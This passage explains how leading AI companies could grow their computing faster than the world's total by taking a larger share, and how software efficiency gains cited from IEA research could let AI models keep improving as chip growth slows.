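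If the world's computing grows more slowly, the leading AI companies could still expand faster for a time by taking a larger share of it. With 25 GW of new capacity a year, the world's stock of computing would grow about 1.6-fold annually, but a group of companies that raised its share from 20% to 80% by 2030 could increase its own computing about 2.2-fold annually. Research cited by the IEA also estimates that better software has halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. AI models could therefore continue to improve while the number of chips grows more slowly, although companies would have less computing for the experiments that lead to better software.
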